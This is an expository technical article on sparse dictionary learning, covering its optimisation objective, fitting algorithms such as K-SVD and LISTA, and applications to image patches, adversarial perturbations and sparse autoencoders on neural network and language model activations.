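# Sparse dictionary learning for neural network activations and adversarial perturbations

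## Dictionaries, sparse codes and adversarial perturbations

Sparse dictionary learning finds one set of directions for describing many vectors, so that each vector is a weighted sum of only a few of those directions. The vectors might be the pixel values of photograph patches or a neural network's activations as it processes an image. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) introduced the approach to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular places and angles. Image-processing researchers later used it for tasks such as removing noise. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network computes, now apply it to activations, mostly through small networks called sparse autoencoders. Fewer papers apply it to adversarial perturbations, which are slight changes to an input that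 make a classifier give a wrong answer.

### The model and its objective

Take a data vector $x$ with $m$ entries. The model is

$$x \approx Dz = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_p d_p .$$

Here $D$ is the dictionary, a matrix whose columns $d_1, \dots, d_p$ are the atoms, and $z$ is the code, a vector with one coefficient per atom. All data vectors share the dictionary, but each has its own code. A code is sparse if it has few non-zero entries. A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more atoms than the data has dimensions ($p > m$). The atoms of an overcomplete dictionary cannot all be at right angles to one another. If the atoms span the space, every vector has infinitely many codes that reconstruct it exactly, so choosing one requires another criterion.

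The analyst starts with neither the dictionary nor the codes and looks for both at once. For $n$ data vectors, Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, write the problem as

$$\min_{D,\, z_1, \dots, z_n} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \tfrac{1}{2} \| x_i - D z_i \|_2^2 + \lambda \| z_i \|_1 \right) \quad \text{subject to } \| d_j \|_2 \le 1 \text{ for every atom } j .$$

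The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the code. The number $\lambda$ sets how much error to accept in exchange for a smaller penalty. According to Mairal and colleagues, a typical setting for images is patches of 10 × 10 pixels (so $m = 100$), 256 atoms and more than 100,000 training patches. Algorithms usually alternate between improving the codes and improving the dictionary.

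The penalty uses the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values of the coefficients. "Sparse" literally refers to the L0 count, the number of coefficients that are not zero. The code (3, 0, −0.5) has an L0 count of 2 and an L1 norm of 3.5. Minimising the L0 count directly is NP-hard for a general dictionary, so with every known algorithm the worst-case search becomes impractically long as the number of atoms grows. The L1 norm is convex, so for a fixed dictionary an algorithm cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not also a global one. *Beyond $\ell_1$ sparse coding in V1* (2023) gives a second reason for the L1 norm's popularity, which is that the two penalties lead to the same code under certain conditions.

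An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the coefficients, sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. For a single coefficient $\alpha$ whose best value without any penalty would be $\beta$, minimising $\tfrac{1}{2}(\beta - \alpha)^2 + \lambda |\alpha|$ gives $\alpha = 0$ whenever $|\beta| \le \lambda$, and otherwise moves $\beta$ towards zero by $\lambda$. A squared penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\alpha^2$, gives $\beta / (1 + \lambda)$ instead, which is closer to zero than $\beta$ but reaches zero only if $\beta$ was already zero. The L1 penalty also makes the surviving coefficients somewhat too small.

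The length of the atoms is bounded because the penalty could otherwise be reduced without making any code sparser. Doubling the length of every atom and halving every coefficient would leave the reconstruction unchanged but halve the penalty, and repeating this would shrink the penalty toward zero.

In a two-dimensional example, the dictionary has three atoms of length one, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the data vector is $(1.2, 1.6)$. This vector equals 2 times the third atom, a code with L1 norm 2. It also equals 1.2 times the first atom plus 1.6 times the second, a code with L1 norm 2.8. The exact codes between these two have the form $(1.2 - 0.6t,\; 1.6 - 0.8t,\; t)$ for $t$ from 0 to 2. Their L1 norm is $2.8 - 0.4t$, which falls as weight shifts to the third atom. The sparse code uses the third atom alone. No exact code has a smaller L1 norm, because the vector has length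 2 and a combination of unit-length atoms cannot be longer than the sum of its coefficients' absolute values.

With $\lambda = 0.1$, minimizing the full objective shrinks the coefficient on the third atom from 2 to 1.9. The error term is then 0.005 and the penalty 0.19, for a total of 0.195. The lowest total using only the first two atoms is 0.27.

The L0 count and the L1 norm agree here, but they do not always. The vector $(1.6, 0.8)$ lies along none of the atoms, so any exact code needs at least two, and any two will do. These two-atom codes all have an L0 count of 2, but their L1 norms differ. The norm is 2 for the first and third atoms, each with coefficient 1, and 2.4 for the first two atoms.

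### The contrast with principal component analysis and k-means

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard tool for finding directions in data. It first finds the direction along which the data varies most. Each later direction captures the most remaining variance at right angles to all earlier ones, so PCA can return at most $m$ directions. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) notes that PCA solves the same factorization problem as dictionary learning when $\lambda = 0$, which removes the sparsity penalty. The clustering algorithm k-means is at the opposite extreme of sparsity. It replaces each vector with the nearest of $p$ centroids, which amounts to a code with a single non-zero entry that always equals 1.

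Suppose every data vector is a random positive or negative multiple of exactly one of the three atoms from the example, with all three equally common and equally strong. The direction of greatest variance is then $(0.6, 0.8)$, so PCA finds the third atom. Its second direction must be perpendicular to the first, so it is $(0.8, -0.6)$, where no data vector lies, and PCA never returns the other two atoms. K-means cannot rebuild both $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(1.2, 1.6)$ from one centroid, even though they differ only in length. It also cannot express a vector as a sum of two centroids. The three-atom dictionary rebuilds every vector in this data set with one coefficient each.

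Olshausen and Field ran this kind of test on artificial images composed of a few overlapping, non-orthogonal Gabor functions (small patches of stripes that fade out towards the edges). Their algorithm started from random atoms and recovered those functions.

Real photographs have structure of this sort, which PCA cannot capture because it uses only correlations between pairs of pixels. In a companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) demonstrated this limitation with a picture of squiggly lines. They measured the joint statistics of all pairs of pixels up to 8 pixels apart and synthesised a new image to match. The lines disappeared, but they returned when the image was synthesised to match the joint statistics of 3 × 3 blocks instead. Pairwise statistics cannot capture an edge because it is a relation among at least three points.

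Mairal and colleagues found that the principal components of 400,000 natural image patches, each 16 × 16 pixels, look like sine waves spread across the whole patch. They got much the same waves from a hand-drawn picture of a tiger, so the waves reflect the fact that patches come from arbitrary positions and reveal little about photographs. A dictionary of 256 atoms learned from natural patches contained small, localised, oriented stripes. However, k-means also produced localised stripes after whitening, a preprocessing step that gives the data equal variance in every direction, which weakens the evidence for sparse coding. An L1 penalty is therefore not needed to find edge-like patterns, although describing one patch as a combination of several patterns at different strengths takes more than k-means.

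Colour is a cleaner case because the data has only three dimensions. In *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes*, Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026) simulated the responses of the eye's three cone types to more than 100 million pixels of natural images. PCA gave three orthogonal axes: one for overall brightness, one contrasting the short-wavelength cones with the other two types, and one contrasting long- with medium-wavelength cones. Belsten et al. then equalised the variance along these axes and fitted six atoms with non-negative coefficients. The atoms lined up with red, green, blue, yellow, black and white.

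The red–green and blue–yellow axes sit at an angle to the PCA axes and are not orthogonal to each other, so the six non-negative atoms are not simply the two ends of each of the three PCA axes. The atoms point where the colour distribution has long tails, meaning that strong colours are rare but more common than a Gaussian distribution would predict. The variances used by PCA carry no information about these tails. The result depends on the number of atoms, however. With five atoms, the same procedure produced only three coloured ones, pointing to red, yellow-green and blue. Dictionary learning does not by itself determine how many atoms there should be.

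Principal components are ordered from most to least variance, but dictionary atoms have no natural order. Flipping the sign of an atom together with its coefficients changes nothing. A more serious difference from PCA is that two rather different sparse codes may describe the same vector almost equally well. Guarantees that a sparse code is the right one generally assume that the atoms overlap little, and Mairal and colleagues warn that learned dictionaries do not meet this condition.

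### Activations, features and superposition

An image classifier passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A layer's activation is the list, or vector, that it produces for a given input. For example, when the input is a photograph of a dog, the activation of a middle layer might be a list of several hundred numbers.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and the usual working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives left-facing curves and dog snouts as examples from image classifiers. In the early layers of the classifier InceptionV1, some single neurons detect curves, so the direction for such a curve feature lies along one coordinate of the activation. The concept of a feature is loose, and the paper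 discusses three candidate definitions without committing firmly to any of them.

If features are directions, the activation for an image with two things in it should be roughly the sum of the activations for each thing alone. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested this with a vision transformer, a type of image model. The activations for a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a cat roughly added up to the activation for a photograph of both. Across ten further examples, the effect was statistically significant for activations and absent for raw pixels. The sample is small, but the comparison with pixels indicates that the additivity comes from the network rather than the photographs.

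Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not perpendicular. A 500-neuron layer in an image classifier, for example, might have to represent thousands of properties, such as snouts, wheels, fur and feathers. At most 500 directions in that layer can be mutually perpendicular, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Features that are present together then interfere, though any one photograph contains only a few of them. In an example from *Math for AI safety* (2026), five features share a plane, and their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart. If two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, reading off the first gives $1 + \cos 72° \approx 1.31$ instead of 1.

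Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks trained on artificial data learn such arrangements. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually all present, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest, much as PCA would. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They say it is very unclear how far this carries over to large networks.

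*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses a stricter definition with two conditions. The feature directions must overlap, and a single decoder must be able to recover every feature to within a stated error. The survey's smallest example stores two features in one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, where each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. A decoder that reads positive values of $h$ as the first feature and negative values as the second fails only when both are present. It explains $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or about 95% at $p = 0.05$. The best linear decoder explains 50%, however rare the features are. A feature that a linear readout fails to find may therefore still be present.

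Under the first condition, the fact that many neurons respond to several unrelated features does not by itself establish superposition, though it is often taken as a sign of it. For example, suppose two features lie along perpendicular directions, each aligned with one neuron. Rotating both directions by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and the features do not interfere.

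In the toy models, an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. This can be written as $x = Dz$, where the feature directions are the atoms of $D$ and the feature strengths are the code $z$. If superposition holds in a trained network and few features are active at a time, then an overcomplete sparse dictionary, unlike PCA or k-means, has the right form for its activations.

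### Adversarial perturbations, fooling rate and transfer

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model give a wrong output. For example, a classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a dog may give it an unrelated label after an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice. Attackers usually compute the change for one image at a time, using full knowledge of the network, either by solving an optimisation problem or by taking a step along the gradient. The perturbation has as many entries as the image, so it is also a vector in input space.

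A universal perturbation is a single perturbation that causes errors on most inputs it is added to. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that they exist for image classifiers. They looked for a vector $v$, no larger than a set limit, such that $k(x + v) \ne k(x)$ for most natural images $x$, where $k(x)$ is the label the classifier gives to $x$. Their algorithm goes through a set of images in turn. If the current $v$ doesn't change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra vector that does, adds it to $v$, and scales or clips the result back to the limit. In one version, no pixel value could change by more than 10, while the largest pixel value in an average image is about 250.

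The fooling rate is the share of inputs whose predicted class changes under a perturbation. It differs from the error rate because it includes inputs that the classifier had already misclassified. For GoogLeNet, one of six networks tested, a universal perturbation computed from 10,000 training images changed the predicted label of 78.9% of the 50,000 held-out ImageNet validation images. Fooling rates across the six networks ranged from 77.8% to 93.7%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also showed that these perturbations are far from unique. By shuffling the training images, they obtained five for GoogLeNet that were nearly orthogonal to one another.

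A perturbation transfers when it is made for one model but also fools another. The table gives fooling rates from the same study for three of the networks. Each row is the network the perturbation was computed for, and each column is the network it was applied to.

| Computed for | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.8% | 78.9% | 45.5% |
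| ResNet-152 | 45.5% | 50.5% | 84.0% |

Perturbations transfer substantially between networks, but unevenly. The VGG-19 perturbation fools GoogLeNet more often than the GoogLeNet perturbation fools VGG-19. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), which builds perturbations from the derivatives of a network's layers with respect to the input, reports cases where a network was fooled more often by a perturbation made for a different network than by its own. All of these classifiers date from 2017 or earlier, so the percentages are not estimates for current ones.

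Dictionary learning can be applied to inputs, activations or perturbations. Atoms learned from input images are recurring patterns in those images, and atoms learned from activations are candidate features of the network. If the perturbations of different images share directions, atoms learned from the perturbations would be adversarial directions, and moving along them can push many inputs into a wrong class.

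## Fitting a dictionary to images

Researchers developed the standard fitting procedure on image patches. The analyst cuts photographs into small patches, subtracts each patch's average brightness, and chooses the number of atoms and the level of sparsity. An algorithm then alternates between finding a code for each patch with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the codes fixed.

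### Preparing the patches

Subtracting each patch's mean pixel value lets the atoms describe patterns rather than overall brightness. In their 2014 survey, Mairal and colleagues report that this substantially improves noise removal, provided the mean is added back afterward. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, did something similar by fixing one atom as a constant patch and using it in every code. Some researchers also whiten the data, because gradual changes in brightness account for most of the variance in photographs and would otherwise dominate the squared error.

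Patches are kept small because learning a dictionary for whole images takes too much computation. Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009), in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, used three settings they considered typical: 8 × 8 grey patches with 256 atoms, 12 × 12 colour patches with 512 atoms, and 16 × 16 grey patches with 1,024 atoms. Researchers choose the number of atoms largely by judgement. Aharon's team chose 441 to match a hand-designed dictionary they wanted to compare against.

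The analyst can set sparsity directly, for example by allowing at most ten non-zero coefficients per patch, or indirectly through the penalty weight $\lambda$. No formula converts $\lambda$ into a number of non-zero coefficients, so choosing $\lambda$ takes some trial and error. In the 2009 experiments, $\lambda = 1.2/\sqrt{m}$ gave about 10 non-zero coefficients for the 8 × 8 patches and about 40 for the larger ones.

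### Finding the codes

Matching pursuit builds a code greedily. It begins with an empty code, so the residual (the part of the data vector not yet explained) is the whole vector. At each step it computes the inner product of the residual with every atom and picks the atom whose inner product has the largest absolute value. It adds that inner product to the atom's coefficient and subtracts the atom's contribution from the residual. It stops when the residual is small enough or the code has reached its allowed size.

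With the dictionary used earlier, whose atoms are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, the data vector $(1, 2)$ has inner products 1, 2 and 2.2. Matching pursuit therefore picks the third atom with coefficient 2.2, which leaves the residual $(-0.32, 0.24)$. It then picks the first atom with coefficient −0.32, which leaves $(0, 0.24)$, and the second atom removes the rest. The final code uses all three atoms, although two would have been enough.

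Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) chooses atoms in the same way, but after each choice it refits the coefficients of all the atoms chosen so far by least squares. In this example, it also picks the third atom and then the first. The refit changes their coefficients to 2.5 and −0.5, which reproduces $(1, 2)$ exactly.

Each step of either method takes about $mp$ multiplications to compute the inner products, or 16,384 for an 8 × 8 patch and 256 atoms. OMP also solves a small least-squares problem at each step. OMP suits an analyst who wants to fix the number of atoms per patch or the reconstruction error.

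A greedy method can pick the wrong atom when atoms overlap. Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, give the classical condition for success. OMP and L1 minimisation both find the sparsest exact code if it has fewer than

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

non-zero entries, where $\mu$, the mutual coherence, is the largest absolute inner product between two different unit-length atoms. In the three-atom dictionary $\mu = 0.8$, so the limit is 1.125 and the guarantee covers only vectors that lie along a single atom. With $\mu = 0.1$, it would cover codes with up to five atoms. This is a worst-case bound, and both methods often succeed beyond it, as OMP did above.

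The iterative soft-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) minimises the L1 objective for a fixed dictionary. Each update takes a gradient step that reduces the reconstruction error and then shrinks every coefficient:

$$z \leftarrow h_{\lambda/L}\!\left(z - \tfrac{1}{L} D^\top (Dz - x)\right), \qquad h_\theta(v) = \operatorname{sign}(v)\,\max(|v| - \theta,\, 0).$$

The soft-thresholding function $h_\theta$ is the L1 shrinkage rule described earlier, with threshold $\theta$. The constant $L$ must be at least the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$ so that the gradient step does not overshoot.

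For the vector $(1.2, 1.6)$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the best code is $(0, 0, 1.9)$, as computed earlier, and $L$ can be 2. Starting from zero, the gradient step gives $(0.6, 0.8, 1.0)$, and soft-thresholding by 0.05 gives $(0.55, 0.75, 0.95)$. This code reconstructs $(1.12, 1.51)$, which is close, but it uses all three atoms. The second update gives $(0.54, 0.745, 0.96)$. The third coefficient then grows by about 0.01 per update, and the other two take more than 90 updates to reach zero. Progress is slow because shifting weight between these atoms barely changes the reconstruction, so only the small penalty drives the shift.

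An ISTA update takes on the order of $mp$ operations. FISTA is a faster version that adds a momentum term based on the previous two updates, but Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, note that it may still need several dozen iterations for an accurate code. Coordinate descent changes one coefficient at a time, choosing the one that would move most, and each change takes only about $p$ operations. Gregor and LeCun considered it among the fastest methods available. However, Mairal's team found that it slowed down considerably on learned dictionaries, whose atoms tend to be highly correlated. They instead used LARS, which computes the solution for every value of $\lambda$ and needs no arbitrary stopping rule.

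### Updating the dictionary

With the codes fixed, the simplest update moves the dictionary a small step down the gradient of the reconstruction error. For one patch, this adds a small multiple of $(x - Dz)z^\top$ to $D$, so each atom moves towards the residual in proportion to its coefficient. Olshausen and Field used this rule, averaged over many patches. The method of optimal directions instead solves a least-squares problem to find the best dictionary for the current codes, but it has to invert a $p \times p$ matrix, which becomes impractical for very large dictionaries.

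K-SVD updates one atom at a time, together with its coefficients. For each atom, the algorithm:

1. collects the patches whose codes use the atom;
2. subtracts the contributions of all the other atoms from those patches;
3. applies singular value decomposition (SVD) to what is left, which gives the single direction, with one coefficient per patch, that fits it best;
4. replaces the atom and its coefficients with that direction and those coefficients.

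K-SVD keeps the codes sparse by applying the SVD only to patches that already use the atom. An SVD over all patches would probably give nearly every patch a non-zero coefficient for that atom. If each code has only one non-zero entry, equal to 1, K-SVD becomes k-means.

Updating the coefficients along with the atom speeds up learning, because later atoms in the same round adjust to the new values. When Aharon and colleagues updated all the atoms in parallel from the same old coefficients, the algorithm typically needed more than four times as many iterations and ended with a worse dictionary.

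They also tested whether K-SVD could recover a known dictionary. They generated 1,500 vectors of 20 dimensions, each a combination of three atoms from a random 50-atom dictionary, and counted how many atoms the algorithm recovered. K-SVD recovered more atoms than a competing probabilistic method, although the gap narrowed with a smaller dictionary and more iterations.

One experiment trained 441 atoms on 11,000 patches from photographs of faces, with at most ten coefficients per patch. Pixels were then deleted from a face outside the training set and filled in from the sparse codes. The learned dictionary filled them in more accurately than two hand-designed dictionaries of the same size, and it compressed the image better, by up to 1–2 decibels at rates below 1.5 bits per pixel. Both tests used a single image of the same kind as the training data, so they show the benefit of adapting a dictionary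 to a narrow class of images.

K-SVD suits moderate data sets, and researchers have also tried it on language model activations. Each round goes through the whole training set, however, which is expensive with millions of patches. Online dictionary learning avoids this by drawing one patch, or a small batch, at a time. After computing the code $z$, the algorithm adds $zz^\top$ to a running matrix $A$ and $xz^\top$ to a running matrix $B$. It then updates each atom in turn:

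$$u_j = \frac{1}{A_{jj}}\left(b_j - D a_j\right) + d_j, \qquad d_j \leftarrow \frac{u_j}{\max(\|u_j\|_2,\, 1)},$$

where $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the $j$-th columns of $A$ and $B$. This is the best choice of atom $j$ given the stored codes and the other atoms, and the division keeps its length at or below one. $A$ and $B$ together hold about 82,000 numbers for 256 atoms and 8 × 8 patches, however many patches the algorithm has seen. The stored codes go out of date as the dictionary changes, so a common refinement gives older ones less weight.

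Mairal and colleagues compared the online algorithm with a batch version of the same program on up to a million patches. The online version reached any given accuracy sooner at every training-set size they tried. Plain stochastic gradient descent gave similar results when its learning rate was carefully tuned, so the online algorithm's main advantage over it was avoiding that tuning.

Neither K-SVD nor online learning is guaranteed to find the best dictionary, because the joint problem is not convex. The 2009 proof shows convergence only to a stationary point, where small changes to the dictionary bring no first-order improvement. In practice, different random starts gave very similar values of the objective, which suggests that the choice of start matters little for reconstruction and sparsity. However, two dictionaries with equal objective values can contain different atoms.

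Some atoms may also be used in almost no codes. The usual remedy is to replace each one with a randomly chosen training patch. Aharon and colleagues instead used the patch that the current dictionary represented worst. When two atoms became nearly parallel, they replaced one of them as well.

### What Olshausen and Field found in photographs

Olshausen and Field used ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest, each 512 × 512 pixels, and filtered them to whiten the data and remove the highest frequencies. They trained 192 atoms on 16 × 16 patches, starting from random values, and reached a stable solution after about 400,000 patch presentations. This dictionary was not overcomplete relative to the 256 pixels in each patch. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), focused on the overcomplete case.

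Most of the atoms were localised, oriented and band-pass. A localised atom is close to zero outside a small part of the patch, an oriented one has stripes running in a particular direction, and a band-pass one responds to detail within a limited range of sizes. Simple cells in the visual cortex have the same three properties, though the measurements matched only approximately. The atoms had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, and were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2.

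The objective rewarded only accurate reconstruction and sparse codes, with no terms for edges, positions or angles. Three penalties, including the L1 norm, gave qualitatively similar results. The localised stripes reflected something about the photographs, since the algorithm found different atoms in other data. When Olshausen and Field built artificial images from single pixels, it returned single pixels, and when they used gratings that filled the whole patch, it returned gratings. Dictionary learning therefore became a method of discovery, because the atoms can reveal components that nobody specified in advance.

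Training also improved compression in the same experiment, reducing the average entropy of the coefficients, a measure of how many bits it takes to store them, from 4.6 to 4.0 bits, with a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance. But a dictionary can compress well without its atoms corresponding to anything meaningful. Evidence that the atoms were meaningful came from the known components of the artificial images and, for the photographs, from the comparison with simple cells.

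### Replacing iteration with a trained network

Iterative solvers were too slow for real-time uses such as object recognition, which needs a code for every patch of every image. Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2008), in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, trained an encoder network to predict the code in one pass. The network multiplied the patch by a trained matrix and applied a fixed type of nonlinear function to each entry of the result.

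A one-layer encoder of this kind computes each coefficient independently. If two atoms are stripes at nearly the same angle, an edge at that angle activates both, even though one would be enough. With an iterative solver, the better-fitting atom can suppress the other, an effect called explaining away. Sparse autoencoders generally use a one-layer encoder too, so they share this limitation.

Gregor and LeCun restored some of the competition with LISTA (learned ISTA). They rewrote the ISTA update as

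$$z^{(t+1)} = h_\theta\!\left(Wx + S z^{(t)}\right),$$

which is the same algorithm as before if $W = D^\top/L$, $S = I - D^\top D/L$ and $\theta = \lambda/L$. The matrix $S$ carries the competition. For the three-atom dictionary with $L = 2$, its entry linking the first and third atoms is −0.3, so a positive coefficient on one pushes the other down. LISTA runs a small, fixed number of these updates as the layers of a network, and treats $W$, $S$ and $\theta$ as parameters to train. The training data are patches paired with their optimal codes, which a conventional solver computes beforehand.

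The table gives the squared error between the predicted and optimal codes for 10 × 10 patches of natural images.

| Dictionary | FISTA, 1 iteration | One layer, tanh function | One layer, soft-thresholding | LISTA, 1 iteration | LISTA, 3 iterations | LISTA, 7 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 atoms | 21 | 8.6 | 3.29 | 1.50 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 400 atoms | 22 | 10.7 | 4.82 | 2.45 | 2.12 | 1.62 |

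FISTA needed 18 iterations with 100 atoms, and 35 with 400 atoms, to match one iteration of LISTA. Gregor and LeCun trained a similar network based on coordinate descent and used its codes to classify handwritten digits. The error rate was 1.42% with ten iterations and 1.33% with exact codes, a difference they considered insignificant. Computing the approximate codes took roughly one-eighteenth as long as computing the exact ones.

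ISTA and FISTA are optimal among methods of their class (Moreau and Bruna, 2016), but that optimality is for the whole class of problems. LISTA can be faster because it has to work for only one dictionary and one kind of input, but this also makes it less general. Running it for more iterations than in training does not guarantee convergence to the right code, and it may be inaccurate on unusual patches even if it is accurate on ordinary ones. That could matter for adversarially perturbed images, which differ from the training data by design.

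### Convolutional dictionaries and the forward pass

Convolutional sparse coding describes a whole image at once instead of cutting it into patches. Its dictionary consists of small filters, each copied to every position in the image, so a single filter can represent the same edge wherever it occurs. With $N$ positions and $q$ filters, the dictionary has $Nq$ atoms, but the algorithm learns only the $q$ filters.

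The classical guarantee is almost useless here, because it allows only a handful of non-zero coefficients in the entire image. Papyan and colleagues therefore use a local measure of sparsity, the largest number of non-zero coefficients affecting any one patch. If this number is below $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\mu)$, the sparsest code in this local sense is unique and the standard methods find it. A large image can then have many active atoms, as long as few of them affect the same patch.

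In their multi-layer model, an image is $x = D_1 z_1$, where the code $z_1$ is itself a sparse combination of atoms from a second dictionary, $z_1 = D_2 z_2$, and so on. The atoms of $D_1$ might be short edges, and the columns of $D_1 D_2$ would then be larger shapes made of those edges.

The simplest way to estimate these codes is to threshold once per layer, without iterating. For non-negative codes, the estimate is

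$$\hat z_i = \max\!\left(D_i^\top \hat z_{i-1} - \beta_i,\; 0\right), \qquad \hat z_0 = x.$$

A layer of a convolutional network computes $\max(W_i^\top \hat z_{i-1} + b_i,\, 0)$, where $W_i$ holds the filters, $b_i$ is the bias, and the maximum with zero is the ReLU function. The two formulas are the same if $W_i = D_i$ and $b_i = -\beta_i$. Requiring non-negative codes loses no generality, since a dictionary can include both an atom and its negative. On this reading, the network's forward pass (its computation from input to output) is a layered thresholding algorithm, and its activations are estimates of sparse codes.

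The algebra is correct, but it applies to any network with ReLU layers, including one with random weights. The activations approximate sparse codes only if the images follow the multi-layer model, with the network's own filters as the dictionaries, and the codes are sparse enough at every layer for the coherence of those filters. Papyan and colleagues take the trained weights as given, so they do not establish that training a classifier produces such dictionaries. They also leave out pooling, which many networks use to summarise neighbouring values. A trained layer may also have positive biases, which cannot act as thresholds.

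One round of thresholding is a crude solver even when the model holds. For the vector $(1.2, 1.6)$ and the three-atom dictionary, the inner products are 1.2, 1.6 and 2. A threshold of 1.7 selects the correct atom but gives it a coefficient of 0.3 instead of 2. A threshold of 1.5 also selects the second atom. If the vector were half as long, either threshold would set every coefficient to zero. The guarantees for thresholding therefore also depend on the ratio between the smallest and largest coefficients, which makes them weaker than those for OMP or L1 minimisation.

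One alternative is to solve a full L1 problem at each layer, which Papyan and colleagues call layered basis pursuit. Romano, Aberdam and colleagues found in *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures* (2018) that this is more robust to adversarial perturbations than layered thresholding, in theory and in tests on three image data sets. In *Deep Dictionary Learning* (2018), Mahdizadehaghdam, Panahi and colleagues also compute the codes by optimisation, running FISTA at every layer, but they train the dictionaries to classify images. The activations in their model are sparse codes by construction, whereas for an ordinary convolutional network this is still a hypothesis.

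## Fitting a dictionary to activations

To fit a dictionary to activations, a researcher runs a trained network on many inputs, records the vectors that one layer produces, and uses them as data in place of image patches. The network does not change. The dictionary model is still $x \approx Dz$, but there may be billions of vectors, each with hundreds or thousands of entries. Most researchers have moved from iterative solvers to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which compute each code in a single pass.

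Most published dictionaries of this kind are fitted to the activations of language models, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Nearly all of these models are transformers, a design in which each layer produces one vector per token. These vectors are the data for fitting a dictionary.

### From word vectors to large language models

The early examples used word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2018) used K-SVD to learn a dictionary of about 2,000 atoms and represented each word with at most five of them. For an ambiguous word such as "tie", different atoms tended to correspond to different meanings, such as the item of clothing and a drawn game.

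A word vector is the same in every sentence, but an activation depends on context. *Transformer Visualization via Dictionary Learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) learned atoms from the activations of BERT, an early transformer. Atoms from the lower layers tended to separate word meanings, and some from higher layers captured patterns across longer stretches of text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) later trained SAEs on small models from the Pythia family. An automated scoring method rated the SAEs' atoms easier to describe than directions from PCA and similar techniques.

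At about the same time, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP layer. These neurons were hard to describe. One responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The team trained SAEs on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms, and examined the 4,096-atom dictionary in detail. Some of its atoms were much more specific than the neurons, such as those for Arabic script and DNA sequences.

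*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) tested whether the method would work on a large model by applying it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million atoms. On average, fewer than 300 atoms were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. One atom responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Many atoms responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to pictures of it, even though the SAEs were trained only on text.

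Claude's weights are private, so outside researchers rely on dictionaries for open models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers every layer of seven models at two settings each, for a total of 544 dictionaries with roughly 32,000 to 128,000 atoms apiece. In one demonstration, a model given an English prompt began mixing Chinese into its answer. The team found a strongly active atom associated with Chinese text, and suppressing it stopped the mixing.

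### Choosing the layer, the data and the dictionary size

Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, a running vector for each token. A researcher can fit a dictionary at any of these three places. McDougall's team fitted dictionaries at all three in every layer, while Qwen-Scope covers only the residual stream.

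Templeton and colleagues fit their dictionaries to the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than the MLP's hidden layer, so training takes less compute, and they expected the middle of the model to contain abstract concepts. They also worried that a network might spread one feature across several layers, so that a dictionary for a single layer's output would capture only part of it. This should be less of a problem in the residual stream, which accumulates the outputs of all earlier layers.

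The text used to collect activations should resemble what the model normally processes. For the base Gemma models, McDougall and colleagues used text from the same distribution as the models' training data. For the chat versions, they took user prompts from public data sets, had the models write responses, and continued training the base dictionaries on the resulting activations.

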